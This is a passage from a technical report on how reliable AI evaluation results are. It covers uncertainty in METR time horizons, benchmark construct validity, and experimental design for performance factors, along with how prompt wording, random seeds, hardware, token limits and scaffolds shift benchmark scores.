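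The interval also omits some uncertainty within the calculation. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%, and leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to a little over seven. METR's rough correction for errors in the human times would lower horizons by another 30% or so, but METR cannot rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including the uncertainty in human times widens the intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. METR reports that the results of reasonable analytic choices generally stay inside its very wide intervals. Analysts can estimate all these effects by reanalyzing METR's own data, but they cannot estimate the difference between the task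 suite and a job that way.

Human time is a stand-in for how hard a task is for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI was nearly flat across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots with the horizons so that readers can see where human time is a poor guide.

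### How benchmark authors support their claims

Bean and colleagues examined how often developers of language-model benchmarks deal with these problems. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model reduced these to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read these and kept 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark.

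About 78% of the 445 benchmarks defined the concept they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only artificial ones. Convenience sampling was the only method in 12.3% and one of several in another 27.0%, though the paper elsewhere gives 27.0% as the total for all benchmarks that used it. Only 7.0% relied entirely on random sampling.

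About 53% offered some evidence of construct validity, while only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. By these figures, benchmark authors neglect error bars even more than validity. But the reviewers accepted weak evidence of validity, such as an author's suggestion that the design captured users' intentions well. Only 31% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

The percentages are approximate, because two reviewers coding the same article agreed only moderately, with an average kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also stops at 2024, before much of the recent work on agents. It counts what authors did, so it cannot show how many of the benchmarks would mislead a buyer.

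### The case for testing in real settings

Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, argue that even a valid test of a model's output leaves out what most people want to know. They distinguish *first-order effects*, such as whether an answer is accurate, from *second-order effects*, the longer-term outcomes of people using the system. Most benchmarks for generative AI pose separate questions and mark each reply, so they do not capture how users phrase requests, whether they trust the answers or what they do next, all of which also affect outcomes. In their scheme, a benchmark can show how often a system answers accurately, but finding out whether AI assistants improve the quality of work requires studying that work.

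They propose that evaluators and the people affected first agree on the problem, the outcome they want and what would happen without the system. *Red teaming*, in which testers try to make the system fail, would then identify failures, and *field testing* would measure how often those failures occur in regular use. Five of the twenty authors work at NPL, so some metrologists share the critics' concern.

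*Reality Check* is a position paper and leaves methods for analysing the contextual data to later work. Field tests also have a validity problem. A trial in one hospital is strong evidence about that hospital, but another hospital may have different patients, software and staff, and the supplier may have replaced the model by the time the trial ends. Schwartz and colleagues do not propose abandoning benchmarks, which remain a much cheaper way to compare models on the same tasks.

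### Replies from the other three groups

Metrologists would treat the gap between the suite and real work as definitional uncertainty and add it to the budget. Take a 12-hour horizon with an interval of a factor of two either way, which METR describes as common. Suppose that real tasks are as hard as test tasks between one and ten times as long, with the factor spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. In natural logarithms, the combined variance is:

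u² = (ln 2 / 2)² + (ln 10 / (2√3))² = 0.12 + 0.44 = 0.56

The best estimate falls to 3.8 hours, and the expanded interval (k = 2) runs from about 50 minutes to 17 hours. Almost four-fifths of the variance comes from the new line in the budget. If the upper limit were 30 instead of 10, the best estimate would be 2.2 hours and the interval would start at 16 minutes. Stating the assumption in the budget is better than leaving it out, but METR's test results provide no basis for choosing between 10 and 30. A single factor may also be the wrong description, because a model could fail at tasks that call for judgement, however short.

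Statisticians reply that an imperfect interval is better than none, since one of 5.3 to 66 hours at least stops readers from treating 12 hours as exact. They can add that trends are more reliable than levels. If real work is always ten times as hard, every model's horizon is ten times too long, but the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

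That defence requires the factor to stay constant. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a program can check the answer. Horizons on checkable tasks could therefore grow faster than horizons on workplace tasks. The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two estimates cover slightly different sets of models. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a somewhat different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

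Certifiers would avoid much of the problem by narrowing the claim. A software firm could draw 200 requests at random from its own records, give them to the model and ask its engineers whether they would use each result. Because the test tasks come from the firm's ordinary work, nobody has to argue that they resemble it. This is the most convincing reply for a buyer with a specific use in mind. But "would use" may be the wrong criterion, since code that looks fine today may be expensive to maintain. The test also cannot show whether the engineers save time overall, and its result is weak evidence about any other firm.

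### Can validity have a number?

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) is one attempt to measure validity itself. Some parts of validity are easy to quantify. Suppose a firm tries 20 models on its own requests and finds a correlation of 0.8 between their benchmark scores and the share of results its engineers accept. This is evidence of *predictive validity*, and the correlation has an ordinary 95% interval of about 0.55 to 0.92. But it supports only the ranking of models. If every measured horizon were ten times the actual one, the two would still correlate perfectly.

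A number for construct validity as a whole is harder to justify. Evaluators can check whether a reasoning test agrees with other reasoning tests and differs from tests of factual knowledge, for example. But two reasoning tests may agree either because both measure reasoning or because larger models do better on both. Truong and Koyejo argue that different underlying structures can produce the same pattern of answers, so evaluators cannot identify the right one from data alone. They would instead build the case for validity from five kinds of evidence: the content of the test, its relation to outcomes, its fit with theory, its performance in other settings and the consequences of using it. Evaluators can attach intervals to many of the individual results, but they have to judge how much each kind of evidence should count.

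## Can the factors that influence performance be found systematically?

An uncertainty budget must include every factor that affects the score, and an operating domain must set a limit for each one. Metrologists and certifiers therefore assume that someone can list the factors. That is reasonable for a micrometer, whose maker knows from physics that temperature matters. Critics doubt that the assumption holds for systems that learn their own features from data. A network may rely on something no engineer would have listed, as the pneumonia detector did when it learned features of individual patients.

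### Lists made before the test

An evaluator usually starts by asking people who know the system and its users. A cause-and-effect diagram helps organise their answers. For an imaginary system that reads number plates, the head of the diagram would be "misread plate", with branches for the camera, the light, the vehicle and the plate itself. In fault tree analysis, the evaluator starts from the same failure and works backwards, asking at each step which events could have caused it, alone or together.

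*Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (O'Brien, 2025) provides ready-made lists of factors for language models that answer questions from a set of documents. The evaluator first obtains a diagram of the system's architecture, because every component and connection may contribute factors. O'Brien groups the factors under the users, their tasks, the documents, the system and its answers. For example, prompts may contain typing errors, jargon or false assumptions, and documents may be poorly scanned or obsolete. Even a simple system has more factors than anyone can test, so the evaluator holds some constant, deliberately varies others, and records those that nobody can control. Recording them takes little effort and allows the evaluator to search the results later.

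The *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (third English edition), from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), sets out a more formal procedure called problem-domain analysis. Developers list attributes of the input and the values each can take. For a system that recognises traffic lights, these might be the colour of the light, the time of day and the weather. Developers then remove impossible combinations, such as snow in Tokyo in summer, and keep rare ones that the system must handle, such as snow in spring. Without this step, nobody can tell whether a gap in the test data matters. For systems with higher safety requirements, developers must also study earlier analyses of similar systems and use a method such as fault trees.

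Comparing the list of factors with the labels in the data can reveal a missing factor before anyone runs a test. AIST's *Reference Guide to Machine Learning Quality Management* (2022) describes a fictional self-driving project whose engineers choose a public set of 100,000 road images with labels for weather, scene and time of day. The customer wants the system to detect objects in all lighting conditions, but no label records how bright an image is. The engineers therefore redefine the problem domain and calculate brightness from the pixels. According to a footnote, the data also lack labels for uphill and downhill roads, which restrict what the camera can see.

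Developers can publish their lists in a *model card*, a short document that describes a model, its intended uses and its known weaknesses. The format that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 has a section for factors, which covers groups of people, instruments such as cameras, and environments. Developers report there which factors could foreseeably matter and which ones they evaluated. A buyer can compare the two to see which relevant factors were not evaluated, but will not learn about factors the developer failed to list.

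### Searching the results for weak subgroups

Once an evaluator has results, they can look for groups of cases on which the system does unusually badly. *Slice finding* automates this search, which is useful because, as *BehaviorBox* (2025) notes, the relevant groups are often hard to know in advance. Some methods search combinations of recorded properties. Others look for patterns in the model's internal representation of the cases, so they may find a group that has no label, and someone then has to work out what its members have in common. *CB-SLICE* (2026) addresses this by using models that first predict concepts a person can understand, such as "dark skin" in a photograph of a mole, and tracing groups of errors back to those concepts.

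Searching many subgroups produces false discoveries. Suppose an evaluator checks 41 properties, none of which has any effect, and reports every difference that passes the usual 5% test. About two will pass by chance, and if the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false report is 88%. The largest difference also tends to look bigger than it is, because the evaluator selected it for being large.

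Two common protections work well together. The evaluator can make the statistical test stricter as the number of subgroups grows, and can check any finding on cases not used in the search. *SubROC* (2025) does both. In *meval*, a toolbox for medical imaging, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) also warn against choosing which subgroups to test after seeing the results.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, searched systematically for factors that influenced the performance of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The model had to find codes in documents made up of linked tables, and it answered 102 of 160 questions correctly. The researchers fixed ten yes/no properties in advance, five of them combinations of the others, and split the questions into two halves. In the first half, they compared error rates on questions with and without each property. They also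 shuffled the yes/no labels 200 times to see what differences chance alone would produce. Any property that stood out had to show a difference of at least 10 points, in the same direction, in the second half.

Six properties passed, and five of them involved questions that needed a long chain of lookups, a difficulty the researchers had built in. The error rate was 65% on long chains and 7.5% on short ones. The difference fell from 67 percentage points in the first half to 48 in the second, which is the kind of drop that selection produces.

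The sixth finding was harder to foresee, because an evaluator might have expected the model to overlook material near the end of the tables. Instead, the model made fewer errors when the rows needed for the answer came late, getting 18 of 80 questions wrong, compared with 40 of 80 otherwise. Repantis and colleagues treat the effect as specific to this experiment. They had already chosen position as a property to check, so the search found an unexpected effect of a listed factor rather than a factor missing from the list.

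The same procedure confirmed no factors on two public benchmarks, but the samples were too small for this to mean much. In simulations of the table experiment, it detected a real difference of 15 points only 9% of the time, and the difference had to be about 36 points for it to succeed 80% of the time. Guarding against false discoveries makes the procedure miss more real ones, and only more test cases reduce both errors.

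### Confounding

A subgroup can also have a real and repeatable weakness that is not caused by the property that defines it. Suppose the plate reader works equally well with two cameras, reading 95% of plates correctly by day and 75% at night. If camera A takes 80% of its pictures by day and camera B only 20%, the overall scores will be 91% for A and 79% for B. The 12-point difference comes entirely from the light, which is a *confounder* because it affects the score and differs between the groups. A larger sample would only make the evaluator more confident, wrongly, that B is the worse camera.

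Comparing the cameras separately by day and at night would reveal the mistake, but only if someone had recorded the time. Researchers who search for subgroups in clinical trials have the same difficulty. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) cautions that the variable that defines a subgroup may only be correlated with the one that changes the treatment's effect.

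The choice of performance measure can be similarly misleading. Sutariya and Petersen trained a classifier to recognise malignant skin lesions and found that its accuracy differed significantly between groups of patients. The differences seemed to come mostly from how common malignant lesions were in each group. If a classifier recognises harmless lesions more reliably than malignant ones, its accuracy will be lower in groups where malignant lesions are more common. The groups did not differ significantly in the probability that the classifier ranks a random malignant lesion above a random harmless one, a measure that does not depend on the proportion of malignant lesions.

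### Crossing the factors

An experiment avoids confounding because the evaluator decides which conditions occur together. Suppose the two cameras now do differ, and the evaluator tests each one by day and at night:

| | Camera A | Camera B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 95% | 93% | 94% |
| Night | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Average | 92.5% | 81.5% | 87% |

An evaluator who varied one factor at a time would have tested camera A by day, then camera B by day, which scored 2 points lower, and camera A at night, which scored 5 points lower. Adding the two losses predicts 88% for camera B at night. The true figure is 70%, and the evaluator could not have inferred the 18-point difference from the three tested cells.

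The *main effect* of a factor is the change it makes on average over the levels of the other factors. Night lowers accuracy from 94% to 80%, a main effect of −14 points. Switching from camera A to camera B lowers it from 92.5% to 81.5%, a main effect of −11. An *interaction* is present when the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Camera B costs 2 points by day and 20 at night, so the interaction is:

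(70 − 90) − (93 − 95) = −18 points

Many textbooks halve this and report −9. Estimating either value requires all four cells, so an evaluator has to *cross* the factors, testing every level of one with every level of the other.

Interactions are also harder to measure precisely. With 200 images in each cell, the 18-point interaction has a standard error of 4.5 points, compared with 2.3 points for each main effect. The evaluator would need four times as many images to measure the interaction as precisely as the main effects.

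Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues (2026), in *CAFE*, ran a crossed experiment on a system that retrieves documents and answers questions from them. They combined three retrieval methods, three language models and a dummy step that did nothing and was switched on or off. Each of the 18 configurations answered the same 50 questions. Another model marked the answers from 0 to 2, and the analysis used a mixed model to account for differences in difficulty between questions. Better retrieval raised the average mark from 0.75 to 1.71. The choice of language model mattered less, and the dummy step had no detectable effect. Including such a step is a simple way to check that the analysis does not find effects where there are none.

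Retrieval and the choice of language model also interacted. Without retrieval, the smallest model averaged 0.36 and the largest 1.13, but the difference was smaller with retrieval. A developer who compared the models without retrieval would therefore overestimate the larger model's advantage in a system that uses it. According to *Legal RAG Bench* (2026), which evaluates similar systems for legal questions, most evaluators in that field neither test for nor report interactions.

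### Too many combinations

The obstacle to crossing everything is the number of cells. With k factors of two levels each, a full factorial design has 2ᵏ cells, so every additional factor doubles the work:

| Two-level factors | One factor at a time | Every pair of values at least once | Full factorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 cells | 4 cells | 4 cells |
| 5 | 6 cells | 6 cells | 32 cells |
| 10 | 11 cells | 6 cells | 1,024 cells |

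A *fractional factorial* design reduces the number of tests by covering only a balanced selection of the cells. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) used one to study five changes to the way small language models are built, running 16 of the 32 possible combinations. The drawback is *aliasing*, which means that some effects cannot be distinguished from each other. In a simple case, an evaluator who tested the plate reader only with camera A by day and camera B at night would see accuracy fall from 95% to 70%, but could not tell whether the camera, the light or the combination was responsible. Designers of larger experiments choose the selection so that the effects they care about are aliased only with complicated interactions that they expect to be small.

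*Combinatorial testing*, which comes from software engineering, is used to find failures rather than to estimate effects. It uses a *covering array*, a set of tests in which every combination of values for any two factors, or any three for more thorough testing, appears at least once. Six tests are enough to cover all pairs of values among ten two-level factors, because each test covers one combination for each of the 45 pairs of factors. The method relies on the assumption, stated in *TestifAI* (2026), that most failures arise from a combination of only a few factors.

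Evaluators can apply the same idea to data they already have by counting how many of the possible pairs occur. A test set with camera A by day and night, and camera B only by day, includes both cameras and both times of day but only three of the four pairs. AIST's guideline uses this check, which it calls coverage. One of its examples is a forecast of shop sales, with five kinds of day, five of weather, seven times of day, four seasons, and a nearby event or none. That makes 1,400 combinations (the guideline gives 700). Covering only the pairs takes at least 35 cases, since each of the seven times of day has to occur with each of the five kinds of weather. At its middle level of rigour, AIST generally requires pairwise coverage of particularly important risk factors. At the highest level, developers set the standard themselves according to the risk, and may need to cover combinations of three.

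In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured how much such shortcuts miss. They gave four small models 1,500 questions about photographs, and damaged the photographs, the wording of the questions, or both. They used five kinds of image damage, such as blur, and five kinds of text damage, such as swapped letters, each at four strengths. Every question therefore had 20 versions with a damaged image, 20 with damaged text and 400 with both. For the two Qwen models, from Alibaba, between 26% and 29% of the questions that passed under all 40 single changes failed under at least one combination. In one example, slight blur and a few misread characters were harmless separately but together changed the answer from "black" to "brown".

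These combined failures were rare, occurring in fewer than 0.6% of the 400 combinations on average. The share of affected questions was high partly because each question had many chances to fail. But about 90% of the failures recurred when Wan and Wang reran the tests, so they were not just noise.

A pairwise covering array of 25 tests found only 53–57% of the affected questions. The array covered every pair of values among four factors, the kind and strength of each sort of damage, but a failure such as the black-to-brown one may depend on all four together. Testing the strongest damage first found 65–68% with the same number of tests. Ordering the tests by where other models had failed found about 80%, so past failures were a better basis for choosing tests than covering the factors evenly.

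The pass rate on a covering array is also a poor estimate of average performance. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) shows that such test sets spread cases almost evenly over the categories, even when some categories are rare in practice. A system that fails one in six of these tests may still be right 99% of the time in use.

### Ranking factors by their share of the variance

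When a score depends on many factors, *variance-based sensitivity indices*, also called Sobol indices, show which ones deserve attention. The first-order index of factor Xᵢ is:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Here Y is the performance. The evaluator averages Y over all the other factors at each level of Xᵢ, then divides the variance of these averages by the total variance of Y. For the plate reader, if day and night are equally common and so are the two cameras, the average is 94% by day and 80% at night, which has a variance of 49. The variance over the four combinations of light and camera is 99.5, so the index for light is 0.49. The camera's index is 0.30, and the interaction between light and camera accounts for the remaining 0.20. A factor's *total* index also includes every interaction it takes part in, which gives 0.70 for light and 0.51 for the camera.

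A factor that acts mainly through interactions can look unimportant on a first-order index. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) examined how the design of a rating scale affects the scores that language models give to texts. For one of its two measures of sensitivity, the scale alone explained 8.9% of the variation, while the interaction between scale and task explained 16.0%.

The indices also depend on how common each condition is. If only one image in ten is taken at night, the camera's first-order index falls from 0.30 to 0.13, although neither camera has changed. An index from a laboratory test may therefore rank the factors wrongly for a particular user. The standard calculation also assumes that the factors vary independently. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which rates how efficiently organisations use language models, reports a first-order index of 0.69 and a total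 index of 0.48 for one input. The first-order index cannot exceed the total index when inputs are independent, and the paper attributes the result to correlated inputs.

### How complete can the list be?

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) raises a more basic objection to designed experiments, which is that they assume performance between two tested conditions lies between the two results. For an aircraft this is mostly true, and physics predicts the exceptions, such as abrupt changes near the speed of sound. For many machine-learning systems, tiny changes in the input can sharply alter the output, and failures can be scattered throughout the permitted range instead of at its edges. Designed experiments then make the system look more predictable than it is. The guidebook accepts them for measuring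 average performance but recommends a separate search for worst cases, in which each result helps to choose the next test.

AIST accepts much of the critics' point. In its guideline, it considers a complete analysis in advance impossible for systems that need machine learning, because engineers who could describe every situation in detail could write ordinary software instead. It advises developers to leave some variation off the list of factors. For example, nobody can describe all the ways people write the digit 8, but a large random sample will contain them in roughly the right proportions.

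This is the best answer to the critics, and it supports the certifiers' insistence on random sampling. If the test cases are drawn at random from the operating domain, unlisted factors occur as often in the test as in use, so the average score is right even if nobody knows which factors affect it. The list of factors is essential for applying the score to a different mix of cases or for knowing where the system is dangerous.

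Evaluators can also estimate how much their list leaves unexplained. In a mixed model that includes the listed factors, the remaining spread in difficulty between questions reflects what those factors do not capture. If adding the factors barely reduces the spread, the list has missed most of what makes a question hard. NIST, for example, found that the writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for models. This check misses any factor that stayed fixed throughout the test.

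### What to do with a factor once found

An evaluator can hold a factor fixed, average over it, report its levels separately or use it to draw the boundary of the domain. Suppose that a third of the plate reader's images come from the night and that each camera takes half of the images at any hour:

| Treatment | Resulting claim |
|---|---|
| Hold the camera fixed | 93.3% with camera A |
| Average over camera and light | 89.3% for this mix of images |
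| Report separately | 95%, 93%, 90% and 70% for the four combinations |
| Draw a boundary | 93.2%, excluding camera B at night |

Fixing a factor is suitable when the user controls it, as with the camera or software version. This requires less testing, but the resulting claim applies only to the level tested. O'Brien recommends keeping the system fixed during a test and retesting after each update, because small changes to the system can noticeably alter its performance.

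Averaging suits factors that vary in use, provided the evaluator knows how often each condition occurs. Any uncertainty about those frequencies belongs in the uncertainty budget. But the average hides the 70%, so separate figures are better when users have different mixes of conditions or when errors under one condition do more harm. Separate figures require enough cases in every cell.

Setting a boundary makes sense when performance under some condition falls below the minimum requirement. Where to set it depends on the interaction between camera and time of day. Excluding all night-time images would discard those from camera A, where performance is 90%, while excluding only camera B at night keeps five-sixths of all images. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) proposes combinatorial methods for mapping the operating domain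 and for recognising when a system is about to leave it. The plate reader needs only a clock and the camera's model number to recognise this. If nobody can recognise a weakness in use, its effect has to stay in the average.

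## How far does the test set-up move the score?

The evaluator chooses the prompt, the sampling settings, the software around the model and the scoring method, whereas night and blur are properties of the images. An uncertainty interval based only on variation between questions omits the effect of any choice held fixed throughout the test. The interval is therefore too narrow if another reasonable choice would have given a noticeably different score.

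Some published intervals leave out even more. Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that MLE-bench and PaperBench, two tests of AI agents, give error bars only for reruns of the same tasks. SWE-bench and the customer-service test τ-bench give no error bars.

Even small set-up effects can matter, because leading models often score almost the same. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) collects results in which Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro all scored between 80.0% and 80.9% on one benchmark. The later Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.6%, so a new model can bring a larger jump. But when scores are this close, a set-up effect of one to three points is enough to change the order.

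### Prompt wording and format

A language model calculates the probability of each token from all the text before it, so a different word or line break in the prompt changes every later probability. This is most likely to change the model's answer when two answers are nearly tied. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues found that prompt formatting alone could move a model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points.

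Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested newer models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They changed the prompts in ways that left the right answer the same and measured the range between the best and worst results for each kind of change:

| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 0.4 points | 5.7 points | 3.2 points |
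| Extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at either end | 3.3 points | 1.6 points | 21.6 points |
| Typos, split words and similar noise | 6.5 points | 9.3 points | 9.4 points |

GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B is a small open model from 2024. The two larger models were much less sensitive to padding, but typos still lowered their scores a lot. Evaluators rarely put typos in their prompts, so the last row mainly concerns the difference between clean tests and real use. Each version ran only once, so the ranges include some run-to-run noise.

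Part of the prompt sensitivity reported in older studies came from the scoring method. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models the same questions in 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% when the scoring program compared the probabilities of the answer options. When another model compared each reply with the reference answer instead, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to about 0.5. On a mathematics test, scores from a well-designed rule-based program were nearly as stable.

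Messing found something similar on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Four wordings gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies reached the length limit before giving an answer. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%.

Some recent models still give answers in the wrong format. In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test on laboratory protocols, GLM 5.2 misformatted 12.1% of its 1,490 answers and Kimi K3 4.2%, while Claude Opus 5 misformatted none. The benchmark scores such answers as zero. If GLM 5.2 had earned half marks on them instead, its score would have been about 6 points higher.

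Individual answers can change between templates even when the average score is stable. Hua and colleagues had people check Gemma-2's answers to 50 GPQA Diamond questions under all 12 templates. On 48% of the questions, Gemma-2 was right under some templates and wrong under others. Most of these changes cancel out in the average.

Agents seem more sensitive to paraphrasing. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from early 2024 to mid-2026 on GAIA and τ-bench, with five paraphrases of each task. They measure prompt robustness as accuracy on the paraphrases divided by accuracy on the original wording, capped at 1. This ratio ranges from 0.76 to 0.96 in their current results, which are in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. At a ratio of 0.84, an agent that scores 75% on the original wording would score 63% on the paraphrases.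 The cap makes the measure somewhat pessimistic, because chance losses lower the ratio but chance gains cannot raise it above 1. The τ-bench part also has only 26 tasks.

Newer models are therefore less sensitive to layout, and wording usually changes scores by a few points or less on short questions with sound scoring. Training explains part of the progress on short questions. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that nearly all models trained to follow instructions were less sensitive than their base models. For agents, Rabanser and colleagues found only modest improvement in the latest models.

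### Temperature and random seed

At temperatures above 0, a language model chooses each token by a weighted random draw, and the seed is the number that starts the random-number generator. An agent's early choices affect its later ones because a different command produces different output, which the model reads before its next step.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between identical runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They ran every combination of three open models, two scaffolds and two temperatures ten times, making 60,000 attempts in total. (A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and instructions and carries out its commands.) For each combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of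 1.5.

For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference d, the number of runs that each agent needs is about:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These run counts apply only to differences on those 500 tasks.

The latest models' scores also vary between runs. *EvoWeb* (2026), which tests coding agents on 32 web applications, ran several models three times. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation was 0.4 points for Claude Fable 5 but about 2.5 for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The scores of those last two models were only 0.1 points apart. On the 200 questions of *ConfidenceBench* (2026), standard deviations over three runs ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.5 to 3.2 points for GPT-5 Mini. All these standard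 deviations are rough estimates because each is based on only three runs.

Rabanser and colleagues measure how consistently an agent passes or fails the same task. They run each task five times, calculate the success rate p̂, and average this quantity over all tasks:

outcome consistency = (2p̂ − 1)²

A task scores 1 for consistency if all five runs give the same result, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. An earlier formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, until outside researchers reported the error and Princeton corrected it. The 15 agents now score between 0.55 and 0.87. On a test with 165 tasks, the size of GAIA, a score of 0.55 corresponds to a standard deviation between runs of about 2.9 points, and 0.87 to about 1.6 points. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

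The ordinary interval already includes random variation between seeds. In their multilingual tests, Sälevä and colleagues separated this variation from the variation due to the choice of questions. They found average standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.8 points between seeds and 0.6 to 1.2 points between resampled sets of questions. An error bar that covers only reruns would miss the variation from the choice of questions, which was the larger of the two.

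The choice of temperature is different because it can change the average score. With one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview, an open model for programming, solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0. With the other scaffold, it solved 34.4% and 19.2%. Mistral's Devstral-2 scored about the same at both of its temperature settings. A temperature of 0 is therefore not a neutral standard for comparing models, and it is not always available. Claude Opus 5 does not accept temperature settings, so *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) used the provider's default.

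### Hardware and batch size

Repeated runs can differ even at temperature 0, where a model always takes the most probable token, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes how this affects commercial services, where servers process several users' requests together. The size of the batch changes how the processors divide up and order the calculations, and a different type of processor can have the same effect. The resulting differences are tiny, but they determine which token comes next when two are nearly tied. In one case from Bjarnason and colleagues, two runs at temperature 0 produced the same 93 tokens about a bug before one continued with "Let me search"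 and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and fixed the bug.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested models at temperature 0 under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With 16-bit numbers in the common BF16 format, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, had a standard deviation of up to 9 points on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam. The exam has 30 questions, so 9 points is fewer than three answers. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation was practically zero. Reasoning models varied more than others, and their two most likely tokens were often nearly tied.

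On a larger test, changes in individual task results partly cancel out. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two equivalent runs of a coding model, M2.7, at temperature 0, and 113 of 980 tasks changed between pass and fail. If these changes were independent, they would move the overall score by about 1.1 points. Scores on single projects, with about 20 tasks each, are much less stable. Another model, GLM-5, scored 60% on one project in its first run and 25% in its second.

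Higher precision or specially written software can make runs identical, which helps engineers find out why an agent failed. But identical runs repeat the same lucky and unlucky choices, so we can't tell from their agreement how the model would do on other hardware.

### Token and time budgets

A model that reaches its token limit before answering fails the question, even if it was about to answer correctly. Some providers count the reasoning and the final answer towards the same limit. Longer reasoning can also improve the answer, so the reasoning budget affects accuracy even when no reply is cut off.

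*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tests how well models check citations in legal briefs. GPT-5.4 caught 64% of the hard cases without reasoning and 82% with high reasoning effort, while its false-alarm rate hardly changed. In *ConfidenceBench*, effort made little difference to GPT-5's accuracy, which was 74.9% at low effort, 76.6% at standard and 75.8% at high. These differences are small enough to be noise.

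Limits affect some models more than others, so comparing models under the same limit does not remove the effect. Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work at a command line, raised its time limit to eight hours per task in version 4.0, and leading models now rarely reach it. The limit on output tokens still hindered Claude Sonnet 5, and the maintainers had not switched on a setting that allows longer outputs. Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. Its score reflects both its ability and the output limit, and a buyer who would use the longer setting cannot tell how much each contributed.

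### Scaffolds and sandboxes

The scaffold determines what an agent can do and what it sees of the results. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the SWE-bench tasks with a minimal scaffold that Bjarnason and colleagues wrote, but 34.9% with R2E-Gym, an independent scaffold with more features. DeepSWE-preview, whose developers trained it with R2E-Gym, solved 31.4% with the minimal scaffold and 34.4% with R2E-Gym. Devstral-2's lead was therefore 32 points with the minimal scaffold but only half a point with R2E-Gym.

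Because this interaction is so large, a model's score is incomplete without the scaffold. Epoch AI reports Terminal-Bench results for combinations of a model and an agent tool. Naming the tool may not be enough, because developers update these programs often. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) isolates the effect of these updates by running one fixed model under 35 successive releases of the same coding tool.

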